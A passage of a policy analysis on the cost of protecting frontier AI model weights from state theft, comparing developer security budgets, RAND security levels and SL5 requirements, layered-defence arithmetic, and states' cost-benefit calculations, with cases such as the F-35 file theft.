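An AI developer whose weights are a high priority for a state has to rely mostly on its own defences, and the richest developers can afford good ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's application to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. The United States spends $109 billion a year on all its intelligence work. But most of Anthropic's money will go to computing power, and outsiders have little evidence of how much it spends on security.

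### What large companies disclose

Companies announce security pledges, yearly spending and sales of security products, which are easy to confuse. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $20 billion for cybersecurity over five years, four times its earlier rate, and Google pledged $10 billion. Neither sum was a budget for protecting the company's own network. Google's, for example, included work on free software that anyone can use.

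| Company | Figure | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 billion over five years from 2021 | Pledge | Security in general, including its products |
| Microsoft | Over $20 billion a year by January 2023 | Sales | What customers pay for security products |
| Microsoft | Equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, 2024 | Staff | A programme to make its systems and products safer |
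| Google | $10 billion over five years from 2021 | Pledge | Its own security and other people's |
| Amazon | Free training, and security keys for some customers, 2021 | Pledge without a sum | Help for the public and customers |
| Meta | Over $13 billion from 2016 to 2021; 40,000 people | Spending and staff | "Safety and security", including the removal of harmful posts |
| JPMorgan Chase | Nearly $600 million a year; over 3,000 staff, 2019 | Yearly spending and staff | Protecting the bank |
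| Bank of America | Over $1 billion a year, 2021 | Yearly spending | Protecting the bank |

Most of these figures are several years old, and current spending is probably higher. The two banks give the best idea of what a large company pays to protect itself, because they don't sell security products. JPMorgan was spending about half a percent of its revenue on security, and Bank of America about 1.1 percent.

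A large budget doesn't guarantee good protection. In 2023, two years into Microsoft's pledge, Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email through the company's cloud service. A federal review board later called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The 34,000 engineers were part of Microsoft's response to such failures. Many were product engineers fixing their own software, so the figure isn't comparable with the size of a bank's security staff.

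### What AI developers disclose

The most specific figure for an AI developer is the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The move was part of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which its security team began in early April. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

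Anthropic said its exposure had been growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that the old controls couldn't handle. During the push, the company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both measures are directly relevant to weight theft, and Anthropic, a leading developer, was still completing them in 2026.

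If the 150 engineers each spent three months on this work, they contributed about 38 person-years. RAND's second-highest attacker grade, OC4, allows 100 people for a year. The engineers' total excludes Anthropic's permanent security staff and the researchers who joined in, but it includes some work on reliability, which does little to prevent theft. At an assumed $1 million a year for each engineer, the transfer cost about $38 million, plus any revenue lost to delayed features.

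The post doesn't give a security budget or the size of the permanent team. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including security against theft, but this is only a stated goal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, likewise ties security controls to what a model can do, not to a sum of money.

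Selling shares to the public will make Anthropic disclose more, but not necessarily its security spending. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the threats in the filing include state-sponsored hackers, employees under pressure to share data, and job applicants with false identities. Listed companies in the United States have to describe each year how they manage cyber risks, but the rule doesn't require them to disclose what they spend.

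The banks' security spending gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion annualized. If Anthropic spent the same share of revenue on security as JPMorgan, it would spend about $180 million a year. At Bank of America's share, it would spend about $370 million. Its real spending could be well outside this range, because it has far fewer offices and employees to protect than a bank but could lose much more from a single theft.

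### What SL5 protection would take

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who belong to the SL5 Task Force, give the clearest list of requirements for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force is a non-profit that draws on security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

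The draft would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger network with no outside connection. Its main requirements would change how a developer works:

| Requirement | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| No link between the protected network and the internet | Customers can't use a protected model online |
| A physical limit on the data leaving an enclave | Large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, so training one model across several sites may be impossible |
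| Only tested and signed code next to the weights | Researchers can't write and run code there as they go |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones in protected areas | Staff leave their phones outside and can't join video calls |
| At least two fully vetted people in protected areas at all times | More staff for every shift |
| Shielded rooms and equipment racks | The company has to plan the building years ahead |
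| Interviews with the most trusted staff and their referees; new checks every 13 months | Slower hiring from a smaller pool |

Some of these costs are easy to estimate. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so a two-person rule takes ten. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, the rule adds $1 million a year per post. Even 50 such posts would add only $50 million a year.

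The limit on outgoing data could cost far more, because it conflicts with selling the model. Suppose the weights take up 5 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need

5,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

At about four bytes per token, the same limit allows 250,000 tokens of output a second, which should be plenty for a company's own research. But a chatbot writing 2.5 billion replies a day, at 300 tokens each, would need a limit about 35 times as high, and an attacker could then copy out the weights in 40 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this protection works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company has to send out.

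They have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that the value of such a company's best model would come increasingly from internal work and less from customers. If they are right, keeping that model offline would cost the company less than it would today, and it could still sell weaker ones. A developer that depends on selling its best model would lose much of its revenue by keeping it offline.

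RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower design, for running finished models but not training them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. RAND says that developers could build such centres now with proven technology, but that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

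Thiergart and colleagues are less confident about existing equipment. They point out that memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depends on a separate processor, and that commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features. Both assessments may be right, since a system that runs one fixed model has fewer parts to secure than one on which researchers train new models every week.

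RAND's summary gives no price for its design, and the Task Force's draft gives none for its requirements. If the protections added 5 to 20 percent to the cost of a $10 billion data centre, they would cost $500 million to $2 billion, but those percentages are guesses. Building the protections in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that draws on 21 experts. Developers are ordering and building data centres very quickly, so each year of delay leaves more to convert.

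Lost computing time might cost more than the building work. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month, or $100 million a day, once all the capacity is ready, which Hindustan Times says the company expects in December 2026. If Anthropic suspected an intruder and shut those machines down for three days, it would waste about $300 million. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this kind of loss complicates decisions about how to contain a breach.

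### The budgets side by side

The table converts each sum into days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which averaged about $90 million a day.

| Sum | Amount | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ceiling for an OC4 operation | $10 million | Under 3 hours |
| The 150 engineers for three months (estimate) | $38 million | 10 hours |
| Security at the banks' share of revenue (estimate) | $180 million to $370 million a year | 2 to 4 days |
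| North Korea's cyber programme (alleged) | $400 million to $800 million a year | 4 to 9 days |
| GENIE, the NSA's break-in programme, 2013 | $652 million a year | 7 days |
| Budget ceiling for an OC5 operation | $1 billion, over several years | 11 days |
| US Cyber Command, attack and defence | Nearly $4 billion a year | 44 days |

The North Korean figure, which RAND's 2024 study repeated, is based on the assumption that hacking takes 10 to 20 percent of the country's military budget. It is no more reliable than the other estimates for North Korea.

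Anthropic could therefore match the budget of an OC5 operation, RAND's top grade, with less than two weeks' revenue. But most of its revenue is already committed. Once the SpaceXAI capacity is running, that contract alone will cost more per month than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in early 2026, which was $2.7 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

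Anthropic's cash flow was still positive, at $3.9 billion for the half-year. On his reading, the $80.7 billion loss in the filing came from revaluing notes when the company's value rose, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic is short of cash. An extra $1 billion for security would have used about a quarter of the half-year's cash flow. Anthropic could afford this, although a smaller developer with a comparable model might not.

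### Why the totals mislead

State budgets cover many targets, so only a small part of GENIE's $652 million could have gone to any one company. Comparing that total with a developer's security budget therefore overstates the state's strength against that developer. Using the budget ceiling for a single operation understates it, because that figure leaves out the capabilities the state already has. Nobody outside the agencies knows enough to correct either error.

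A developer has to divide its security budget among many kinds of attack. According to RAND's 2024 study, strong protection against one kind does not protect against the others. If a company divided $300 million evenly among the study's 38 ways of getting at weights, it would spend about $8 million on each, while an OC4 operation could spend $10 million on whichever looked least defended. This comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because many defences work against several methods. A limit on outgoing data, for example, hinders a thief who got in with a stolen password as much as one who used a zero-day.

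The size of weight files also helps the defender. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because an employee can memorise a research idea or pass it on in conversation, but can't do either with terabytes of data. A developer that can't protect everything equally might sensibly spend most on the few places that hold the weights.

It would still face more than one state. If four states each had a 20 percent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

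1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent

None of the four attackers would need to outspend the developer, but a single improvement in defence can make all four attempts harder, and the developer pays for it only once.

IAPS argues that AI developers probably underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach, which can also harm national security and other firms. Suppose a security measure costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion, the measure would save the company only $300 million on average, so the company won't buy it. But if the same theft would cost the whole country $20 billion, the measure would save the country $2 billion on average, and the country would want the company to buy it.

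The size of the largest developers weakens this argument. CBS News reports that investors may value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so a theft that took 1 percent off its value would cost shareholders $10 billion. The same measure would then save them $1 billion. But the company's value would fall only if investors learned of the theft and cared about it, so a theft that a state kept secret would not lower it.

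Trained staff are one shortage that money can't quickly fix. Product engineers can retire old systems and tighten access rules, but few have hunted for state intruders inside a network. People who have done so usually learned it over years, often in government, and AI companies don't increase the total number by hiring them from each other. Anthropic's use of its own product engineers may partly reflect this shortage, though the work also needed people who knew its systems.

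Some useful equipment and information isn't on general sale. Thiergart and colleagues note that only the government and its contractors can get the strongest class of American network encryption devices. They also propose a private version of the government's background questionnaire, but a company can check the answers only against sources open to it, and they doubt that this is enough against a top-priority operation. For example, a company could clear an employee without knowing that an intelligence agency had seen that person meet a foreign officer.

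*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and help pay for protections that no single company could justify commercially. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements for the paper. Better information sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Special hardware to hold the weights came eighth for importance but was not among the six most cost-effective measures. Most of those six were standards, guidance and planning.

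Several of the paper's contributors, including its lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The conflict of interest matters less for their recommendation on intelligence sharing, which would help Irregular's business less than the testing standards they also recommend.

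Companies would also have to share information with the government. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the intruder was acting alone. An intelligence agency might have known otherwise, or recognised the same methods from attacks on other firms. But IAPS adds that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so access to official secrets and equipment would not by itself make a developer safe.

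## Does the attacker's cost rise steeply as defences improve?

A developer can spend heavily on security and hardly change what a theft costs, because the attacker needs only one way in. A new defence raises the cost only if it closes the cheapest route, and then only to the cost of the next cheapest. The attacker's cost therefore tends to rise in jumps, and the size of each jump depends on which routes remain open.

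### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

The most systematic public estimates come from the 2024 RAND study, whose experts scored each of its 38 attack methods for each of the five attacker grades. Each score represents the chance that one operation of that grade would succeed against one target, from 1 (up to 20 percent) and 2 (20 to 40 percent) up to 5 (more than 80 percent).

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
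|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Putting pressure on the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a deliberate flaw in the access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Even an amateur has a fair chance of deceiving somebody. Bribery becomes likely to work at OC3, where the budget ceiling rises from $10,000 to $1 million, but its score doesn't improve when the ceiling rises to $10 million. Getting an agent hired is unlikely to work below OC4, and a planted flaw is unlikely to work even at OC5. The last three methods in the table are among eight that RAND considers probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. The study's summary puts the number at about a dozen, which suggests that the boundary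 is rough.

The RAND team first asked experts for estimates, then sent them draft scores over several rounds and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may reflect either agreement or lack of attention. The team discarded opinions that contradicted known cases.

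The scores are also for attacks on an average, poorly defended technology company at SL1, the lowest security level. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't show how much each improvement in defences would add to the attacker's costs.

By these estimates, an OC5 operation would probably be a waste of money against such a company. An OC4 attempt to get an agent hired has about an even chance of success. At least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time, and the three would cost at most $30 million, against a ceiling of $1 billion for one OC5 operation.

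### How much each security level should add

RAND's definitions of its security levels include a ceiling on the attacker's budget, which rises from $10,000 at SL2 to $1 billion at SL5. The steep rise in cost therefore comes from the definitions, and whether the recommended measures would achieve it is a matter of judgment.

The experts mostly agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about the whole approach to SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a developer could pay for all of SL5 and barely raise the cost of theft for a state that badly wanted its weights. The experts also disagreed about hardware limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective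 and harmful to legitimate work.

In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND noted that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. If so, most of the increases in the attacker's cost that experts agree on have already happened.

### The arithmetic of layers

Defenders usually prepare for attackers with unexpected abilities by building several layers of defence. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it would still hold after every other layer had failed.

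Let C be the cost of one attempt, p the chance of getting through one layer, and n the number of layers. Then, if the layers really are independent,

expected cost of one success = C / pⁿ

Suppose an attempt costs $10 million and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each layer. The expected cost of a successful theft is $20 million with one layer and $320 million with five. But if the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding one weakness that opens all five layers, the cost stays at $20 million. A stolen administrator account that controls every layer would have this effect.

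Real systems probably fall between these extremes. In the last column of the table, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a weakness that bypasses every layer, and otherwise has to get through the layers one by one.

| Layers | All independent | One weakness opens all | 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $19 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $20 million | $35 million |
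| 4 | $160 million | $20 million | $91 million |
| 5 | $320 million | $20 million | $125 million |
| 8 | $2.56 billion | $20 million | $186 million |

With a 5 percent chance of a shared weakness, the attacker's cost cannot exceed $10 million / 0.05 = $200 million, however many layers the company builds. Going from eight layers to 16 would add only about $14 million. Halving the chance of a shared weakness instead would raise the cost to about $350 million, so a company with several layers should probably spend its next dollar looking for weaknesses they share.

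The protection from independent layers also depends on how many exploits the attacker has. RAND warns that protecting against someone with two zero-days is very different from protecting against someone with 50. If any one exploit has a 10 percent chance of opening a given layer, an attacker with two exploits gets through a layer 19 percent of the time, and through all five about once in 4,000 attempts. An attacker with 50 gets through a layer more than 99 percent of the time, and through all five 97 percent of the time. The state would risk exposing many tools on one target, but it might accept that for a top-priority operation.

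### Where costs have risen and where they haven't

Exploit prices are some evidence that good defences are expensive to beat. Brokers advertise payouts of millions of dollars for an iPhone exploit chain but much less for a flaw in an edge device. The 2024 RAND study gives a range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a 250-fold difference.

The sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz suggests that isolating a network can also make an attack much harder. According to a Yahoo News report cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside, and had to attack five suppliers first.

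But many attackers avoid the expensive defences. Thieves broke into the password manager LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Hackers reached the payment data of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Better encryption at either company would not have blocked these routes.

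RAND also found a phishing service on sale for $400 a month that could defeat common forms of multi-factor authentication. Physical security keys, which are part of the SL2 benchmark, resist this kind of phishing. They are also cheap, so they probably give a developer the best return on security spending.

Isolated networks are also less isolated than they look. One expert told the RAND team that automated tests of secret and top-secret American government networks detected about 300 unintended communications a year. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Some attacks have also become cheaper. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room by using $3,000 of equipment to pick up a computer's electrical emissions.

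People may be the weakness that is hardest to make expensive to exploit, but a company can reduce the number with access to the weights. The SL3 benchmark lets at most 20 people make copies of the weights and requires several people to approve each copy. If 2 percent of staff would help a spy for the right price, a group of 1,000 people with access would include about 20 willing helpers. A group of 20 would have a 33 percent chance of including at least one, and only a 6 percent chance of including at least two, which the spy would need if two people had to cooperate. This defence needs little equipment but makes work less convenient, and the experts disagreed about whether cutting access to the low tens was necessary or even feasible.

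### What changes when both sides spend more

Scholars have argued for years about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that they lean towards thinking attackers do, but have reached no consensus.

The Belfer Center brief on Slayton's research attributes the attacker's apparent advantage mainly to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management, and says the advantage shrinks as operations become more complex. Stealing weights has a simple goal, copying a file, but good layered defences would make the operation complex. On this view, a well-run company could raise the attacker's cost a good deal, while a badly run one might spend the same money and raise it very little.

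Smythe argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that American officials overrate attack partly because they confuse espionage and disruption with operations that degrade a system. He thinks the skills needed to degrade systems give the defender a cost advantage. If he is right, the defender's advantage in a case like Stuxnet may not carry over to theft.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment. It argues that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides search very little, the attacker finds few flaws. As both search more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. When both search almost exhaustively, the defender has already found nearly every flaw the attacker could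 use.

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. If f is that share and the defender fixes everything it finds, then

chance that the attacker has a working flaw = 1 − (1 − f(1 − f))¹⁰

The table also shows what happens if the defender fixes only 90 percent of the flaws it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 90% |
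|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

Once both sides search thoroughly, the attacker's chance falls back to 9 percent if the defender fixes everything, but only to 68 percent if one fix in ten never arrives. AI tools have been finding flaws much faster than vendors have confirmed and fixed them, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed, so software may be in the middle of the table for some time. A company can reach the bottom row sooner for a small piece of software that it controls and can update at once, which is a reason to put as little code as possible next to the weights.

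### What AI agents do to the cost of labour

Trained operators are scarcer than money for most states, so software that did their work would weaken one of the main limits on attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Later models have probably done better.

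Twenty hours of work costs about $3,500 at the $350,000 per person that the NSA's GENIE programme spent in 2013. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it would be cheaper than a person if each attempt cost less than about $1,050. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can do much of the routine work inside a weakly defended network, but poor evidence about whether it can stay hidden for months in a well-guarded one.

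Cheaper labour would also reduce the attacker's total cost by a smaller proportion than it reduces the price of labour. Suppose $7 million of a $10 million attempt pays for work that AI agents can do at a tenth of the price. The attempt then costs $3.7 million, and the expected cost of getting through five independent layers falls from $320 million to $118 million. Human agents, servers and physical access would still cost $3 million per attempt even if the AI were free.

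A change in the attacker's odds matters more, because it applies at every layer. If AI raised the attacker's chance at each layer from 50 to 70 percent, the expected cost would fall to about $60 million, or to $22 million with the saving on labour. If AI instead helped the defender and cut the chance to 35 percent, the expected cost would be about $700 million even with that saving. A fairly small difference in how much AI helps each side could therefore make the theft about 30 times as expensive.

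Cheap attempts also encourage a state to make more of them, which may hurt it as well as help it. An agent that makes more noise raises the chance of exposure. If exposure would cost the state $22 million, and AI raised the chance of it by 30 percentage points, the expected loss would grow by $6.6 million, more than the $6.3 million saved on labour. A state could avoid this by giving its AI agents only tools it could accept losing, but such tools would be less likely to work against a strong defence.

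Defenders can use AI to watch their networks around the clock, which few companies have enough skilled people to do well. They also know their own systems and can test them without hiding. But they have to act on what the AI finds, and they can't experiment as freely on a network that customers depend on. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that whether AI favours attackers or defenders will vary from tool to tool and depend partly on decisions about research and deployment. It also warns defenders against relying too much on AI or centralising too much of their technology. If a company used the same AI system to guard all five of its layers, an attacker who learned to fool that system could get through all five at the cost of getting through one.

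## Would a higher cost change a state's decision to steal frontier weights?

A state could find that a theft pays and still decide against it, because it can get much of the same benefit more cheaply. Let p be the chance that the theft succeeds, V the value of the weights to the state and C the direct cost of the operation, with q and L still the chance of exposure and the loss from it. If A is the net value of the best alternative, the state should steal when

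pV − C − qL > A

Suppose that the weights are worth $5 billion and the theft has a 30 percent chance of success. It costs $1 billion, RAND's ceiling for its top attacker grade, OC5. Exposure has a 50 percent chance and would cost the state $0.5 billion. Then, in billions,

0.3 × 5 − 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The theft is worth $250 million on average after costs, so a state would attempt it if it had no alternative, but not if it had one worth $400 million. With that alternative, a cost above $850 million would prevent the theft, compared with $1.25 billion without it.

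The table gives the highest cost at which theft is still better than that alternative, with the same expected loss from exposure. "None" means the alternative is better even if the theft is free.

| Value of the weights | 30% chance of success | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None | None |
| $5 billion | $850 million | None | None |
| $50 billion | $14.35 billion | $4.35 billion | None |
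| $500 billion | $149 billion | $49 billion | $4.35 billion |

If the weights are worth $50 billion or more, a developer has little hope of making the theft too expensive, but it might make success unlikely enough to deter a state. Independent layers of defence make success less likely, provided that no single weakness opens them all.

### What stolen weights are worth

Nobody has published a price for a stolen frontier model. For a state that could train a similar model itself, stolen weights are worth roughly the money and time they save. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the cost of frontier training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. Three years of growth at that rate would raise the cost of a training run from Gemini Ultra's nearly $200 million to about $2.8 billion. This is a projection, and the trend may have changed since 2024.

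The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that spending presumably serves customers.

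A value of $5 billion is therefore plausible for a state that would otherwise have to repeat the work. The value would be lower for a state without the chips to run the model widely, and could be higher for one that couldn't build such a model at any price.

The value of stolen weights also falls quickly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If weights worth $5 billion lose their value evenly over four months, they lose $1.25 billion a month. A delay of about 20 days would erase the $250 million gain in the example. The cap on outgoing data in the earlier illustration of SL5, RAND's highest security level, would delay a thief by 58 days.

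But the gap is wider for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A state that stole a model for hacking would therefore have longer to use it before open models caught up. A thief who took an unreleased model would also gain time, because these comparisons start at a model's release. If the weights were worth $50 billion, the $400 million alternative would become the better choice only after a delay had used up more than three and a half of the four months.

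### The alternatives

The cheapest alternative that still draws on the leading models is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The firms allegedly used resellers to get around geographic restrictions and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among developers. Collecting 10 billion tokens at an assumed $25 per million would cost $250,000, or 1/4,000 of the cost of the theft in the example, though the firm would still have to train its own model on the answers.

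The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew and that the firms saved a good deal of time and money, but don't estimate how much. Some details look careless. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025, but the general accusation doesn't depend on that date.

Open-weight models are free to download, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models on particular tasks. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, the four-month gap depends partly on distillation and could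 widen if American companies managed to stop the practice.

A state with its own AI laboratories might prefer to steal research ideas rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing as the leader. A training run that cost it $500 million would cost the leader about $177 million, so stealing a year's worth of ideas would save it about $323 million on that run and some money on later ones. It could also skip some of the failed experiments that take up most of a developer's research computing.

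Ideas are easier to steal, too. Participants in the RAND study thought that getting them through people was highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. A state can also hire people who already know the ideas, often legally. The Chinese start-up that recruited the Google engineer Linwei Ding offered him about $14,800 a month. The advantage of stealing weights is that the thief gets a finished model and doesn't need a team that can apply the ideas. The weights may also reveal some of the methods behind the model.

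The comparison so far assumes that a state must choose, but Chinese companies can distil American models while Chinese spies try to steal the weights. An alternative then matters only because it makes the weights less useful. If the state already has a substitute worth G, a successful theft adds only V − G, and the state should steal when

p(V − G) − C − qL > 0

With the same numbers, the theft stops being worthwhile only when G exceeds about $830 million. When the state had to choose between the theft and the alternative, an alternative worth more than $250 million was enough to make the theft not worthwhile. The threshold is higher here because a state that fails to steal the weights still has the alternative.

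Closing off the alternatives could therefore make stealing weights more tempting. If a developer stopped all distillation, or kept its best model offline, stealing the weights would be the only way to get the model's capabilities. The developer still has reason to prevent distillation, which erodes its lead, but it should probably protect its weights better before closing the easier routes.

### Money or scarce teams

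The largest programmes can afford $1 billion, which is less than 1 percent of what the United States spends on intelligence in a year. But the same sum is more than the highest estimate of North Korea's yearly cyber budget.

The leading states are more likely to run short of people and access than of money. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so is expensive enough that they have to choose their targets carefully. If the team sent after the weights would otherwise have produced intelligence worth $600 million, the theft in the example turns from a $250 million gain into a $350 million loss.

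A higher cost would stop a state that regarded model weights as one target among many. It would do much less to restrain a state that ranked them first, because that state would take people from its least important operation. For example, a service with ten first-rate teams would give up only its tenth-best project. Defences that tied up several teams for years would make it give up better projects too.

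China may already have some of the scarce access it would need to steal weights. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90 percent sure that Chinese spies were inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence. If he is right, the additional cost of a theft would not include placing those spies.

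### The F-35 and C-17 files

The theft of American aircraft designs is the usual example of a prize worth far more than it cost to steal. Ladish puts the cost of the F-35 fighter's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. In the best-documented thefts, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, and two Chinese military officers took files on the F-35, the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport plane. They worked together until Canadian police arrested Su in 2014. Sciutto (2019), in *The Shadow War*, says three operatives did this over five years. That much labour would cost about $5 million at the rate of the NSA's GENIE programme. Paganini (2014), in *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors*, reports that the group received about $1 million to build a team and infrastructure outside China.

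Su's main contribution was knowing what was worth stealing. The hackers sent him a 1,467-page list of files, and he marked 146 files and folders for them to steal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Someone stealing model weights needs less of this help, because the target is a single large file or set of files.

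Estimates of what the files were worth differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Value |
|---|---|
| Research and development for the C-17, in the hackers' own report | $3.4 billion |
| F-35 flight test plan, nearly 60,000 hours of skilled work | About $12 million, at the $200 an hour that prosecutors used for C-17 engineers |
| Seven C-17 technical manuals, prosecutors' estimate | $1.9 million |
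| The same manuals, defence expert's estimate | About $740,000 |

The first figure, from Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*, is the cost of the whole programme, and the hackers got only part of it. They had a reason to impress the people paying them, and an FBI agent warned that they might have exaggerated their success. The prosecutors' figure is too low as a total because it covers a tiny fraction of the files. But the flight test plan alone cost more than twice as much to write as the whole operation probably cost in wages, so the theft was very likely a bargain.

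It is harder to tell how much China gained. Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014) cites a Washington Times report that F-35 data stolen in 2007, before Su's group started, went into China's J-20 fighter, but adds that Chinese firms still struggled to match Western engines. American officers told Sciutto that China's J-31 fighter and Y-20 transport were at best poor copies. A former FBI counterintelligence head thought the loss of F-35 data was a huge problem. The officers may have wanted to play down a rival's aircraft, and the former FBI official may have overstated the loss because he had spent his career fighting this kind of theft.

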